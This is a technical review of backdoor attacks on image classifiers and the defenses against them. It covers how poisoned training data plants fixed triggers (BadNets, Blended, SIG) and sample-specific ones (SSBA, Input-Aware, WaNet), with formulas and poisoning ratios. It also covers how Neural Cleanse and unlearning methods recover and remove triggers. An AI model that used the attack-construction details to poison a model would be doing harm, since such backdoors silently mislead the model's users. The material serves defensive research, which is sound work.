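# Fixed and sample-specific backdoor triggers, and which unlearning strategy suits each

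## Backdoors, target labels and unlearning

A backdoor attack makes an image classifier give a wrong answer, chosen by the attacker, whenever a picture contains a particular change. The classifier still works normally on other pictures. The change is called the trigger, and the attacker's chosen answer is the target label. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes two early examples. The first, a classifier of handwritten digits, misread them when a small pattern appeared in the corner of the image. The second, a classifier of American street signs, could mistake a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it for a speed limit sign. Its accuracy on signs without the note fell by less than 1%.

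Backdoor triggers are broadly either fixed or sample-specific. A fixed-trigger attack, also called a trigger-additive attack, adds or mixes the same pattern into every image. Blended, for example, mixes in one picture at low opacity. A sample-specific attack computes a different change for each image, as SSBA does when it uses a neural encoder to hide a text string in the picture. Removing a backdoor usually requires searching for the trigger first. Published measurements only partly support the natural assumption that a search aimed at one known target label suits fixed triggers and fails on sample-specific ones.

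### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Most of these attacks work through the training data. In the usual version, as *NT-ML* (2025) describes it, the attacker adds the trigger to randomly chosen training images and changes their labels to the target label. The victim then trains normally on the whole set. In the clean-label version, the attacker adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, which is harder to notice but succeeds less often. Blended and SSBA both change the labels.

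The poisoning ratio, the share of training images that the attacker alters, can be small. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that 1% and 5% were the most common ratios. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defenses, tested ratios from 0.1% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, that range is 50 to 5,000 altered images.

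So few images are enough because only the trigger predicts the label they share. They come from every class, so their ordinary content doesn't predict it. Training lowers the model's error on all its labelled examples, and the easiest way to lower it on the poisoned ones is to associate the trigger with the target label. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, describes the result as a shortcut, an extra direction in the space of images along which an image of any class can cross into the target class. Images without the trigger lie elsewhere in that space, and the model still classifies them much as before.

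This section uses the notation of *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Let $x$ be a clean image, $y$ its true label, $\Delta$ the trigger, $g(x;\Delta)$ the triggered image, $h_\theta$ the classifier with weights $\theta$, and $\hat{y}$ the target label. A backdoor succeeds when $h_\theta(x)=y$ for most clean images and $h_\theta(g(x;\Delta))=\hat{y}$ for most triggered ones. The change in pixels, $g(x;\Delta)-x$, depends on $g$ as well as $\Delta$. In a sample-specific attack, it varies from image to image even when the attacker uses the same $\Delta$ throughout, such as the same hidden string.

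### What the defender has and what the defender knows

In this setting, the defender acts after the model has been trained. For example, a company may have downloaded a model from a public repository without knowing who prepared the training data. Checking accuracy on held-out images will not reveal a backdoor, because backdoored models are designed to classify clean images correctly. Abad and colleagues classify nearly 60% of the defenses they reviewed as post-training.

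Such a defender can inspect and change the model's weights and has a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, but has no poisoned images and has never seen the trigger. Wei and colleagues give every defense 5% of the training data. For CIFAR-10, that is 2,500 images, or about 250 per class. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, it is 25 per class. Neither set is enough to train a good replacement from scratch. A defender who controls training is much better placed. *SCR* (2026), for example, assumes full access to the training set, so the defender has the poisoned images but still has to identify them.

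Abad and colleagues object that people who download a model rarely have even a small set of clean images from its training data. They suggest that images drawn from the same distribution would be a more realistic assumption. Results obtained with 5% of the original data may therefore somewhat overstate how well the defenses work.

Defenders also differ in what they know about the attack. Wei and colleagues assume that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target label. Such a defender can only run an untargeted search, which looks for changes that make the model give a wrong answer, no matter which one.

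A defender who knows the target label can search only for changes that produce that label, and can leave images of the target class out of the search. Few defenders would be told the label, but they may be able to estimate it. For each label, Wang and colleagues look for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to images from all other classes. A label that needs an abnormally small pattern is probably the target. A defender who knows the label still may not know how the attacker changes the pixels.

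The best-informed defender knows the trigger and can add it to every clean image available. If the trigger is a fixed patch, a single triggered image may be enough to reveal it. SSBA changes each image differently, so the defender would need the encoder that computes the changes.

### Unlearning, with the trigger and without it

Backdoor unlearning means fine-tuning a backdoored model so that triggered images, or stand-ins for them, no longer receive the target label. "Unlearning" also refers to a different task, removing a person's data from a model at their request. In that task, the model's owner can identify the records and wants roughly the model that training without them would have produced. A defender against a backdoor does not have the poisoned records and cannot identify them, and wants to change how the model behaves on triggered inputs.

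The two tasks share an ideal. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, call backdoor unlearning complete when the repaired model matches, on both clean and poisoned inputs, a model that never learned the backdoor. Defenders cannot check this demanding standard directly because they don't have the never-poisoned model.

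With the trigger in hand, the procedure is simple. Take a clean image $x$ with label $y$, add the trigger, and train the model to answer $y$ on the result, while also training on untouched images so that ordinary accuracy survives. In symbols, for some loss $\ell$ that measures error and some weight $\lambda$, the defender minimizes

$$\ell(h_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\,\ell(h_\theta(g(x;\Delta)),y)$$

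averaged over the clean set. This works, as *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) explains, because triggered images now arrive with the true labels of many different classes, and the trigger stops being a feature of the target class.

Wang and colleagues tested this ideal case. For most of their models, they took a 10% sample of the clean training data, stamped the attacker's original trigger on a fifth of it, left the labels unchanged and fine-tuned for one pass. For comparison, they also fine-tuned on the same sample without triggers. The figures below give the attack success rate (ASR), roughly the share of triggered images to which the model assigns the target label.

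| Backdoored model | ASR before | After fine-tuning with the original trigger | After fine-tuning on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.90% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.40% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| PubFig (faces) | 97.03% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 99.90% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

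Fine-tuning with the real trigger nearly eliminated the backdoor in all six models. Accuracy on clean images usually fell only slightly, though the traffic-sign model dropped from 96.51% to 90.06%. Fine-tuning on clean images alone had almost no effect on the backdoors in the first four models, which had learned them from poisoned data, as in BadNets. It was far more effective on the two Trojan models, whose attacker had tuned the trigger to activate particular neurons. All six triggers were fixed patterns, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same method would work on a sample-specific trigger if the defender somehow had the encoder.

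Wu and colleagues offer a plausible reason why fine-tuning on clean images does so little to weaken a backdoor, based on a comparison of poisoning ratios under a clean-label attack. At a ratio of 5%, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so there was little error to correct and the weights hardly changed. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning disturbed the backdoor much more.

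The post-training defender needs triggered images but has none, so every practical unlearning method uses substitutes, which it must find by searching the model. According to Zhu and colleagues, the backdoored model should give a good substitute the target label, while a clean model should still give it the true label. The defender can test the first condition if the target label is known. Testing the second requires a clean model, which the defender lacks, so methods can only approximate this condition, for example by keeping the change to the image small.

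The usual search tool comes from research on adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image, computed from the model, that make the model misclassify it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds them in repeated steps. Starting from a change $\delta$ at or near zero, it computes how the model's error on the true label would respond to a small shift in each pixel, moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error, and then trims $\delta$ back into the perturbation set $S$, the collection of changes that the search may use (typically all those below some size limit). One step reads

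$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(h_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_S$ the trimming. For a targeted search the steps instead reduce the error on the chosen label.

Wei and colleagues argue for using such perturbations as stand-ins for the trigger. If the attacker's change to every image, $g(x;\Delta)-x$, lies inside $S$, then the worst change in $S$ must fool the model at least as often as the trigger does, so a model that no change in $S$ can fool has no working backdoor. The bound is valid but loose, because clean models have adversarial perturbations too, and a search may well find ones unrelated to the attacker. Wei and colleagues found that indiscriminate training against adversarial perturbations lowered accuracy a good deal while the backdoor's strength fluctuated.

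The number of images a change works on does not reliably separate backdoor triggers from adversarial perturbations. Wang and colleagues describe an adversarial perturbation as a change that works on one image and a backdoor trigger as one that works on all. But Gu and colleagues had already noted universal perturbations, single changes that fool a model on many different images, and a sample-specific trigger is made for one image. The remaining difference is that an attacker put the backdoor there during training, which a search with access only to the finished model cannot observe directly.

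### Measuring a repair

Three measures recur in this literature. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the target label is "airplane". Clean accuracy is the share of all 1,000 unmodified images that the model classifies correctly, so a model that gets 930 right scores 93%. For the other two measures, the tester adds the trigger to the 900 images that do not show airplanes. The tester leaves out the 100 airplane images because "airplane" is their correct label, and including them would add about 93 apparent attack successes even for a model with no backdoor.

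ASR is the share of those 900 triggered images that the model labels "airplane". Recovered accuracy (R-ACC in the papers) is the share that receive their true label. The two cannot add up to more than 100%, but they can easily add up to less, since the model may label a triggered image of a dog as neither "dog" nor "airplane".

| Label given to the 900 triggered images | Before repair | Repair A | Repair B |
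|---|---|---|---|
| Target label (ASR) | 882 (98%) | 9 (1%) | 9 (1%) |
| True label (recovered accuracy) | 16 (1.8%) | 405 (45%) | 810 (90%) |
| Some other wrong label | 2 (0.2%) | 486 (54%) | 81 (9%) |

Repairs A and B are equally good if we measure only ASR. But after repair A, an attacker can still make the model misclassify more than half of the inputs by adding the trigger. The attacker just can't choose which wrong label the model outputs.

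Real defenses can end up like repair A. Wei and colleagues tested Fine-pruning on CIFAR-10 against a sample-specific attack called Input-Aware. Fine-pruning removes neurons suspected of serving the backdoor and then fine-tunes the model. ASR fell to 0.04%, but recovered accuracy reached only 44.54%, although the model classified 91.74% of clean images correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, against an attack that slightly warps each picture, the same defense left an ASR of 3.94% and a recovered accuracy of 2.38%.

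What a defense optimizes partly explains this. Wei and colleagues want to minimize the rate at which triggered images receive the target label, which is the ASR, and a model can bring that to zero by assigning the images to any other class. Their unlearning loss has the same limitation. If the backdoored model gives a stand-in the wrong label $\tilde{y}$, the loss is $-\log(1-p_{\tilde{y}})$, where $p_{\tilde{y}}$ is the probability that the model under repair assigns to that label. The loss reaches zero when $p_{\tilde{y}}$ does, regardless of which other classes receive the probability. Fine-tuning on true labels, as in the ideal case, directly optimizes for recovery.

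The share of triggered images that end up in some third class also depends on the dataset. Wu and colleagues found that it grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) to Tiny ImageNet (200). Some of this is ordinary inaccuracy, since their standard network classifies only 57.81% of clean Tiny ImageNet images correctly and is unlikely to do much better on triggered ones. But inaccuracy cannot explain all of it, because the share was larger on GTSRB, which has 43 traffic-sign classes, than on CIFAR-10, even though the same network is more accurate on GTSRB (98.11%) than on CIFAR-10 (93.65%).

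Papers often omit at least one of ASR, clean accuracy and recovered accuracy. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of the defenses published at AI conferences reported ASR and about 48% reported clean accuracy, compared with about 80% and 39% at security conferences. Some papers also combine ASR and clean accuracy into a defense effectiveness rating, which rises with the drop in ASR and falls with any loss of clean accuracy, but does not include recovered accuracy. In the Input-Aware test, Fine-pruning earned the highest rating of seven defenses, 99.11%, ahead of Neural Cleanse at 98.75%, although Neural Cleanse restored the true label to 90.87% of the triggered images, about twice as many as Fine-pruning.

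## How the Blended and SSBA triggers are made

A defender must decide which kinds of change to consider before searching for a stand-in trigger, because a search restricted to small patches may never find a trigger that alters the whole image. Knowing how attackers change the pixels helps with this decision. Throughout, an image $x$ is a grid of numbers between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), and $\odot$ multiplies two grids pixel by pixel.

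### From the BadNets patch to Blended

BadNets pastes a small pattern over one part of the image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write the poisoned image as

$$(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p$$

where $p$ is the pattern and $m$ is a mask, equal to 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The patch hides the pixels beneath it and leaves the others alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, which introduced SSBA, give the example of a 3×3 white square in the lower right corner. On a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, that square covers 9 of 1,024 pixels.

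Blended came from an attempt to make the trigger harder for people to notice. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a faint copy of a second picture into the whole image:

$$(1-\alpha)x+\alpha p$$

Here $\alpha$ is the opacity of the pattern. This is the BadNets formula with a mask that equals $\alpha$ at every pixel. Chen and colleagues also tried blending a pattern into only part of the photograph, such as a semi-transparent pair of glasses over the eyes.

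Any picture can serve as the pattern. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a square of random noise to attack a face recognition system that distinguished 1,283 people. The opacity didn't have to be the same in training and in use. After they added 115 photographs with Hello Kitty at an opacity of 0.02, the trained model gave the target label to 83.00% of images carrying the cartoon at 0.2, and to 37.26% of images carrying it at 0.1. The noise pattern needed a higher opacity. With 115 photographs at 0.2, the attack succeeded 53.74% of the time when the test images carried the noise at 0.2, and 97.43% of the time at 0.5. The poisoned models always gave the target label when shown the pattern with no face behind it.

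These models had therefore learned to react to the pattern at a range of opacities, including some absent from the training data, so a defender's stand-in trigger may not have to match the attacker's opacity exactly.

Wei and colleagues use $\alpha=0.2$, the default in BackdoorBench. They note that a value this large visibly changes the image and makes Blended very hard for every defense. The trigger's visibility also depends on its pattern. At 0.2, Chen and colleagues could clearly see the Hello Kitty pattern as a watermark but still found the random noise hard to spot.

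Two pixels are enough to show what the blend does. Suppose the pattern has the value 1.0 at both of them and $\alpha=0.2$.

| | Darker pixel | Brighter pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| After blending | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.36 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.84 |
| Change | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The same pattern, at the same opacity, changes the darker pixel four times as much. With a pattern value of 0.5 the two changes would even have opposite signs, +0.06 and −0.06. In general the change is

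$$\big[(1-\alpha)x+\alpha p\big]-x=\alpha(p-x)$$

so it depends on the image as well as on the pattern. Blended adds $\alpha p$, which is the same every time, and also dims the original picture to 80% of its strength, which is not.

A single perturbation added to all images can't reproduce Blended exactly, but it can come close. If $\bar{x}$ is the average image, the perturbation $\alpha(p-\bar{x})$ differs from the true change by $\alpha(\bar{x}-x)$, which is one fifth of the distance between the image and the average. For a pixel 0.25 brighter than average, the error is 0.05.

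### How SSBA hides a string in a picture

SSBA borrows from steganography, the practice of hiding data inside other data. Li and colleagues follow the design of Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019), in *StegaStamp*, a system for hiding web links in printed photographs so that a phone camera can read them. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a picture and a string and produces a residual, a faint image of the same size that carries the string. Adding the residual to the picture gives the poisoned image,

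$$x+G(x)$$

where $G(x)$ is the residual for that picture and the attacker's fixed string. The decoder takes the finished image and tries to recover the string.

Two later papers, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) and *GhostEncoder* (2023), use this formula and take the residual $G(x)$ to be the trigger. *GhostEncoder* adapts the technique to models that learn without labels.

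In the StegaStamp version, the string is 100 bits long. One layer of the encoder turns the bits into a 50×50 grid and enlarges it to the size of the picture. This grid and the picture's color channels go into a U-Net, a network that condenses an image into coarse features and then rebuilds it at full detail. The U-Net outputs the residual. Because it processes the message and the picture together, the same 100 bits can produce a different residual on a face than on a tree. The decoder corrects small perspective distortions, then estimates each bit.

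Li and colleagues train the two networks together, on clean images, to minimize a weighted sum of four losses:

$$L=2.0\,L_R+1.5\,L_P+0.5\,L_C+1.5\,L_M$$

- $L_R$ is the squared size of the residual.
- $L_P$ is a perceptual loss, called LPIPS, which compares the two pictures by the features that another neural network extracts from them and so penalizes differences that people would notice.
- $L_C$ comes from a critic, a third network that learns to tell pictures with a hidden message from pictures without one.
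- $L_M$ is the decoder's error on the string.

An encoder that left every picture unchanged would do perfectly on $L_R$ and $L_P$, but the decoder couldn't recover the message. The message loss prevents this. Tancik and colleagues found that the order of training mattered, so they set the weights of the three image losses to zero until the decoder was accurate, then raised them. This way, the networks learned to transmit the message before learning to make it faint. They also had to penalize changes near the image border more heavily, because the encoder had started to put distracting patterns there.

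None of the four losses involves the classifier or the target label. The attacker picks a string, which can be the name of the target class or a random character. They then run the encoder on some training images, relabel those images and hand over the data. After that, the attacker needs only the encoder and the string. Training the encoder took Li and colleagues 7 hours 35 minutes on their ImageNet images, and encoding one image takes about 0.2 seconds.

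Li and colleagues say that the classifier learns to map the hidden string to the target label. That may be right, but the poisoned images have also all passed through the same encoder, which could leave a similar texture in each of them. The classifier could learn to respond to that texture without decoding the string. The difference matters to a defender because a shared texture should be easier to imitate.

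### How well SSBA works as an attack

Li and colleagues tested SSBA on two datasets. One was a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 200 classes and 100,000 training images. The other contained 38,000 photographs of 100 celebrities from the face dataset MS-Celeb-1M. They used 80% of these for training. All images were 224×224 pixels, and the attacker poisoned 10% of the training set. The table gives the results for ResNet-18, a standard network.

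| Attack | ImageNet: clean accuracy | ImageNet: ASR | Faces: clean accuracy | Faces: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.1% |
| BadNets | 85.9% | 99.7% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Blended (small square only) | 85.1% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 99.1% |
| SSBA | 85.5% | 99.5% | 96.5% | 100% |

SSBA succeeds about as often as a plain white patch and lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Poisoning 2% of the training images was enough for an ASR above 95% on both datasets. Changing the target label or the encoder's training dataset made almost no difference. An encoder trained on faces produced an ASR of 99.4% against the ImageNet classifier, so an attacker can train one encoder and reuse it on other images of the same size.

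For the "Blended" row, Li and colleagues made their BadNets trigger, a 20×20 white square, 90% transparent. The Blended attack in BackdoorBench instead blends a picture into the whole image, so we can't use their comparison to judge SSBA against that attack.

The triggers also worked on images unlike anything in the training data. Li and colleagues hid the string in 1,000 photographs from another dataset and in 1,000 images of random noise, and the poisoned models gave the target label to at least 99.9% of them.

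Li and colleagues also computed the residual for one test image, added it to a different test image, and counted how often the backdoor still activated. ASR fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet, but only from 100% to 98.1% on faces. A residual made for one face therefore works on nearly all the others, as one would expect of a fixed trigger. They suggest that faces resemble each other enough for a residual to transfer, and call for further study. Even the ImageNet figure is far above the 0.0% rate at which a clean model gave the target label by mistake.

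So SSBA is less sample-specific than its name implies, and how specific it is depends on the data. A defender who recovered the residual for one face could probably use it on the other faces, but on ImageNet a residual recovered from one image would fail on about three images in four.

### "Additive" and "sample-specific" are separate properties

A backdoor trigger can be both additive and specific to each image. Li and colleagues describe SSBA's triggers as "sample-specific invisible additive noises". "Sample-specific" means that the pattern differs from image to image, and "additive" means that it is inserted by adding it to the image.

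Li and colleagues define an attack as sample-specific if the triggers it puts into any two different images are different. They give Blended as an example of an attack that is not sample-specific, since $p$ is always the same. But they use "trigger" inconsistently, to mean the pattern in Blended and the change in pixels in SSBA. If the trigger is the change in pixels, Blended is sample-specific too, since $\alpha(p-x)$ differs for any two different images. SSBA is not sample-specific if the trigger is whatever the attacker keeps constant, since the string never changes.

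The two attacks still differ because a defender who finds Blended's pattern can mix it into any image, but needs the encoder to use SSBA's string. This is a reason to ask whether the pattern is the same for every image, and to treat the change in pixels as a separate question.

"Additive" is slippery as well. Any poisoned image at all is the original plus some difference, so in its loosest sense the word excludes nothing. In its strictest sense, an attack is additive if it adds exactly the same numbers to every image. The clearest example is SIG, by Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*. On traffic signs, it adds a faint pattern of vertical stripes,

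$$x+v,\qquad v_{ij}=A\sin(2\pi jf/w)$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of a pixel, $w$ is the width of the picture, $f=6$ is the number of waves across it and $A=20$ is their height on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. SIG is a clean-label attack, and so needs many more poisoned images from the target class. In a related test on handwritten digits, with a slow brightness ramp in place of the stripes, Barni and colleagues altered 30% of the target digit's images and reached success rates between 49% and 73% for four different targets. Strengthening the ramp at test time raised the rates to between 87% and 92%.

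LF is nearly as simple. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found that most triggers leave sharp, fine-grained traces that natural photographs lack, and that a detector trained on these traces caught 98.5% of triggered images. They therefore built a smooth trigger. The method starts from a blank pattern and goes through clean images, using a trained classifier to compute a change that moves each image toward the target label. It blurs each change and adds it to the pattern. The poisoned image is $x$ plus a multiple of the finished pattern, rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 97.25% of the time. LF's trigger is a smoothed universal perturbation, and the attacker finds it with much the same kind of search that defenders use.

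Input-Aware keeps the BadNets formula but uses a generator network to compute the trigger from each image. Nguyen and Tran set a stricter standard than Li and colleagues by requiring that triggers differ substantially between images and that a trigger made for one image not work on another. Without an added constraint, the generator converges to the same trigger for every image, so they add a loss that penalizes similar triggers. They also train the classifier to answer correctly when an image carries another image's trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.32% of the time, while the model still classified 88.16% of images with swapped triggers correctly. SSBA has no such training, and its results on faces would fall far short of this standard. However, Input-Aware requires the attacker to control the classifier's training, whereas SSBA only requires access to some of the data.

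In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) bend the picture slightly without adding anything to it. They draw random offsets for a 4×4 grid of points, interpolate smoothly between them to get a warping field $M$ for the whole image, and move the pixels of every image according to that field. The warp changes nothing in a region of uniform color but can change a lot along a sharp edge. Their first models learned small pixel-level artifacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. To prevent this, they also trained on images with randomly altered warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp would trigger the backdoor. The resulting attack succeeded 99.55% of the time on CIFAR-10.

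The table classifies the seven attacks by the two questions. The last column gives the categories Wu and colleagues assign them in their benchmark.

| Attack | Poisoned image | Same pattern for every image? | Simple addition? | Category in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | $(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p$ | Yes | No, the patch replaces pixels | Additive, sample-agnostic |
| Blended | $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha p$ | Yes | Not quite, the image also fades | Additive, sample-agnostic |
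| SIG | $x+v$ | Yes | Yes | Additive, sample-agnostic |
| LF | $x+\lambda r$, then rescaled | Yes | Nearly | Additive, sample-agnostic |
| Input-Aware | $(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p$, with the trigger computed from $x$ | No | No, the pattern replaces pixels | Additive, sample-specific |
| WaNet | $W(x,M)$ | Yes, one warping field | No, pixels move | Non-additive, sample-specific |
| SSBA | $x+G(x)$ | No | Yes, but of a different residual each time | Non-additive, sample-specific |

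Wu and colleagues use "additive" loosely enough to include patches, yet they list SSBA as non-additive, although the paper that introduced it describes it as additive. Either label is defensible, because SSBA's last step is an addition, but the values it adds are ones a network computes from the image. WaNet is harder to classify. Its attacker uses one warping field for every image, just as Blended's attacker uses one picture, but the benchmark lists WaNet as sample-specific because the resulting change in pixels varies. By that criterion, Blended would also be sample-specific.

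The 20 attacks that Wu and colleagues categorize cover all four combinations of additive or non-additive and fixed or sample-specific triggers. Two of the attacks are non-additive but use the same trigger for every image. Still, five of the six sample-specific attacks are also non-additive, which probably explains why people conflate the two properties.

### The size and spread of the changes

Searches are usually limited to changes below a certain size, so it matters whether a trigger counts as small, which depends on the measure. Li and colleagues report the largest change to any single pixel, on the 0–255 scale, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of the average squared change that is higher for smaller changes. Converting PSNR back into brightness levels gives the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is roughly the typical change. The table shows this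 conversion for their ImageNet triggers and adds figures calculated from the formulas for SIG and for Blended at full size.

| Trigger | Largest change, out of 255 | Typical change over the whole image | Where the change falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 20×20 square | 235.6 | about 13 | 0.8% of pixels |
| The same square at 10% opacity | 23.4 | about 1.3 | 0.8% of pixels |
| SSBA | 83.2 | about 11 | Whole image |
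| SIG, height 20 | 20 | about 14 | Nearly whole image |
| Blended, $\alpha=0.2$ | at most 51 | one fifth of the typical gap between pattern and image | Nearly whole image |

If Blended's pattern and the picture typically differ by 80 levels, for example, the typical change is 16, which is more than SSBA's, but the largest change can't exceed 51, well below SSBA's 83. BadNets and SSBA have similar typical changes, although BadNets changes only one corner of the picture and SSBA spreads its changes across it.

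A defender's search for a trigger that lets every pixel change by up to 0.2 (51 levels) covers every change Blended can make at $\alpha=0.2$, whatever the pattern, and easily covers SIG too. The limit excludes the white BadNets square on a dark background and SSBA's largest changes, which are about 0.33. The search might still work against SSBA, because SSBA's typical change is only about 0.04. The limit might cut off a few peaks but leave most of the residual intact, and the weakened trigger might still work. Li and colleagues' two measures can't confirm this because they don't show how many pixels come near the maximum.

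A limit on the number of altered pixels, by contrast, suits the BadNets square but rules out all triggers that cover the whole picture. Zeng and colleagues argue that existing methods for reconstructing triggers likewise often assume a local patch, and so work poorly against a smooth pattern like their own.

The SSBA figures also come from ImageNet images of 224×224 pixels. Most comparisons of unlearning methods use CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 32 or 64 pixels wide. An encoder has far fewer pixels to hide its string in and may have to change each one more, so a limit based on the ImageNet figures could be too tight.

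## Recovering one trigger for a known label

If an attacker puts the same trigger on every image, a defender who knows the target label can try to reconstruct that trigger once and then train the model to ignore it. The reconstruction step, called trigger inversion, uses optimization to search for an input change that makes the model assign a given label to clean images. Wang and colleagues introduced this approach in Neural Cleanse, and many later defenses modify their search.

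### How Neural Cleanse works

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger has the BadNets form, $(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p$, and looks for the mask $m$ and the pattern $p$. In BadNets every mask value is 0 or 1, but Wang and colleagues allow anything in between so that an optimizer can adjust the mask gradually. For a candidate label $t$, the search minimizes

$$\ell\big(h_\theta((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

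averaged over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the model gives stamped images the label $t$. The second, $\|m\|_1$, is the sum of the mask's values, which for a solid patch is the number of pixels it covers. The weight $\lambda$ changes during the search so that more than 99% of the images still receive the label $t$.

The penalty shrinks the mask to roughly the smallest change that still produces the target label. Without the penalty, the search could paste a picture of the target class over the whole image, which would work for any label on any model.

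Neural Cleanse runs this search for every label. The smallest change that sends all images to the attacker's label can't be larger than the attacker's own trigger. The other labels have no planted trigger, so they should need larger changes.

Wang and colleagues compare each mask with the median to decide whether it is unusually small. Suppose a model has ten labels and the search finds masks of size 12, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100. The median is 77.5, and the median distance from it is 12.5. They multiply that distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and get 18.5. The smallest mask is 65.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 65.5 / 18.5, or about 3.5. The next smallest has an index of 0.9. They flag any label with a small mask and an index above 2.

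All six backdoored models scored above 3, and the clean versions all scored below 2. The method also raised some false alarms. In the YouTube Face model, which has 1,283 labels, it flagged 23 clean labels along with the real target.

The repair follows the ideal procedure described earlier, fine-tuning the model on stamped images with their true labels, but uses the recovered trigger instead of the attacker's. How well this works depends on how closely the recovered trigger matches what the model learned. The table compares the sizes of the original and recovered masks.

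| Model | Original mask | Recovered mask | Recovered / original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.0 | 75% |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.7 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 91% |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.1 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16% |

The recovered triggers all had an ASR above 97.5%, slightly higher than the originals. In the first four models, the recovered patch was in the same corner as the real one, with some pixels missing or the wrong color. In the two Trojan models, the recovered patch was somewhere else in the image and looked different.

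The recovered trigger still activated the same neurons as the original. Wang and colleagues measured the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the backdoor. In the Trojan Square model, these neurons' average activation was 2.14 on clean images, 8.10 with the recovered trigger and 17.11 with the original. A recovered trigger can therefore set off the backdoor even if it looks nothing like the attacker's, though it may do so less strongly.

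*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps an existing trigger-recovery algorithm but changes the training step. Its method, DELETE, takes the original model's probabilities for an image, sets the unwanted label's to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and trains the model toward the result. Suppose a backdoored model gives a stamped dog 98% "airplane", 1.5% "dog" and 0.5% "cat". The training target would be 75% "dog" and 25% "cat". This doesn't require true labels, but the target favors the true class only if the original model gave it the second-highest probability. For a 3×3 trigger, the paper reports improvements of 6.96% and 4.19% over other unlearning methods.

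### What a known label saves

A defender who knows the target label can skip the loop over labels and the outlier test. The defender then runs one search, followed by stamping and fine-tuning, instead of 10 searches for a model with 10 classes or 200 for a model with 200 classes.

On the YouTube Face model, Wang and colleagues' search took an average of 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283. At that speed, the 199 searches saved by knowing the label on a 200-class model would have taken about 48 minutes. A full scan of their larger Trojan models could take up to 17 days. When the label is unknown, the scan can be shortened because the ranking of the labels settles after about ten rounds of optimization. They stopped early and ran the full search only on the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones, which took 1.3 hours.

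Knowing the target label also eliminates false alarms about other labels. But the defender then has no masks for other labels to compare with the target's, which makes it hard to judge whether a mask of size 60, for example, is unusually small. A few extra searches on random labels could restore that comparison.

### Why patches are easier than Blended or SSBA

Neural Cleanse is well suited to small patches. Its formula can reproduce a patch exactly, and the same pattern works on every image. The penalty also favors a small patch because its mask is small, with a size of 9 for a 3×3 square.

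The formula can also reproduce Blended exactly, with a mask equal to 0.2 at every pixel. But on a 32×32 image that mask has a size of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, nearly 23 times that of the patch. On a 64×64 Tiny ImageNet image, it is about 819. The search may well find a trigger with a smaller mask that sends images to the target label but is largely unrelated to the blended picture. If the label is unknown, the target's mask may also be no smaller than those for other labels.

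Even an opaque patch can be too big for Neural Cleanse to detect. In *UMA*, Zhao, Li and Chen (2024) built models with a rectangular patch covering about 14% of the image, and their anomaly index under Neural Cleanse was below 2. On a 32×32 image, that patch covers about 143 pixels, which is still less than the mask size Blended requires.

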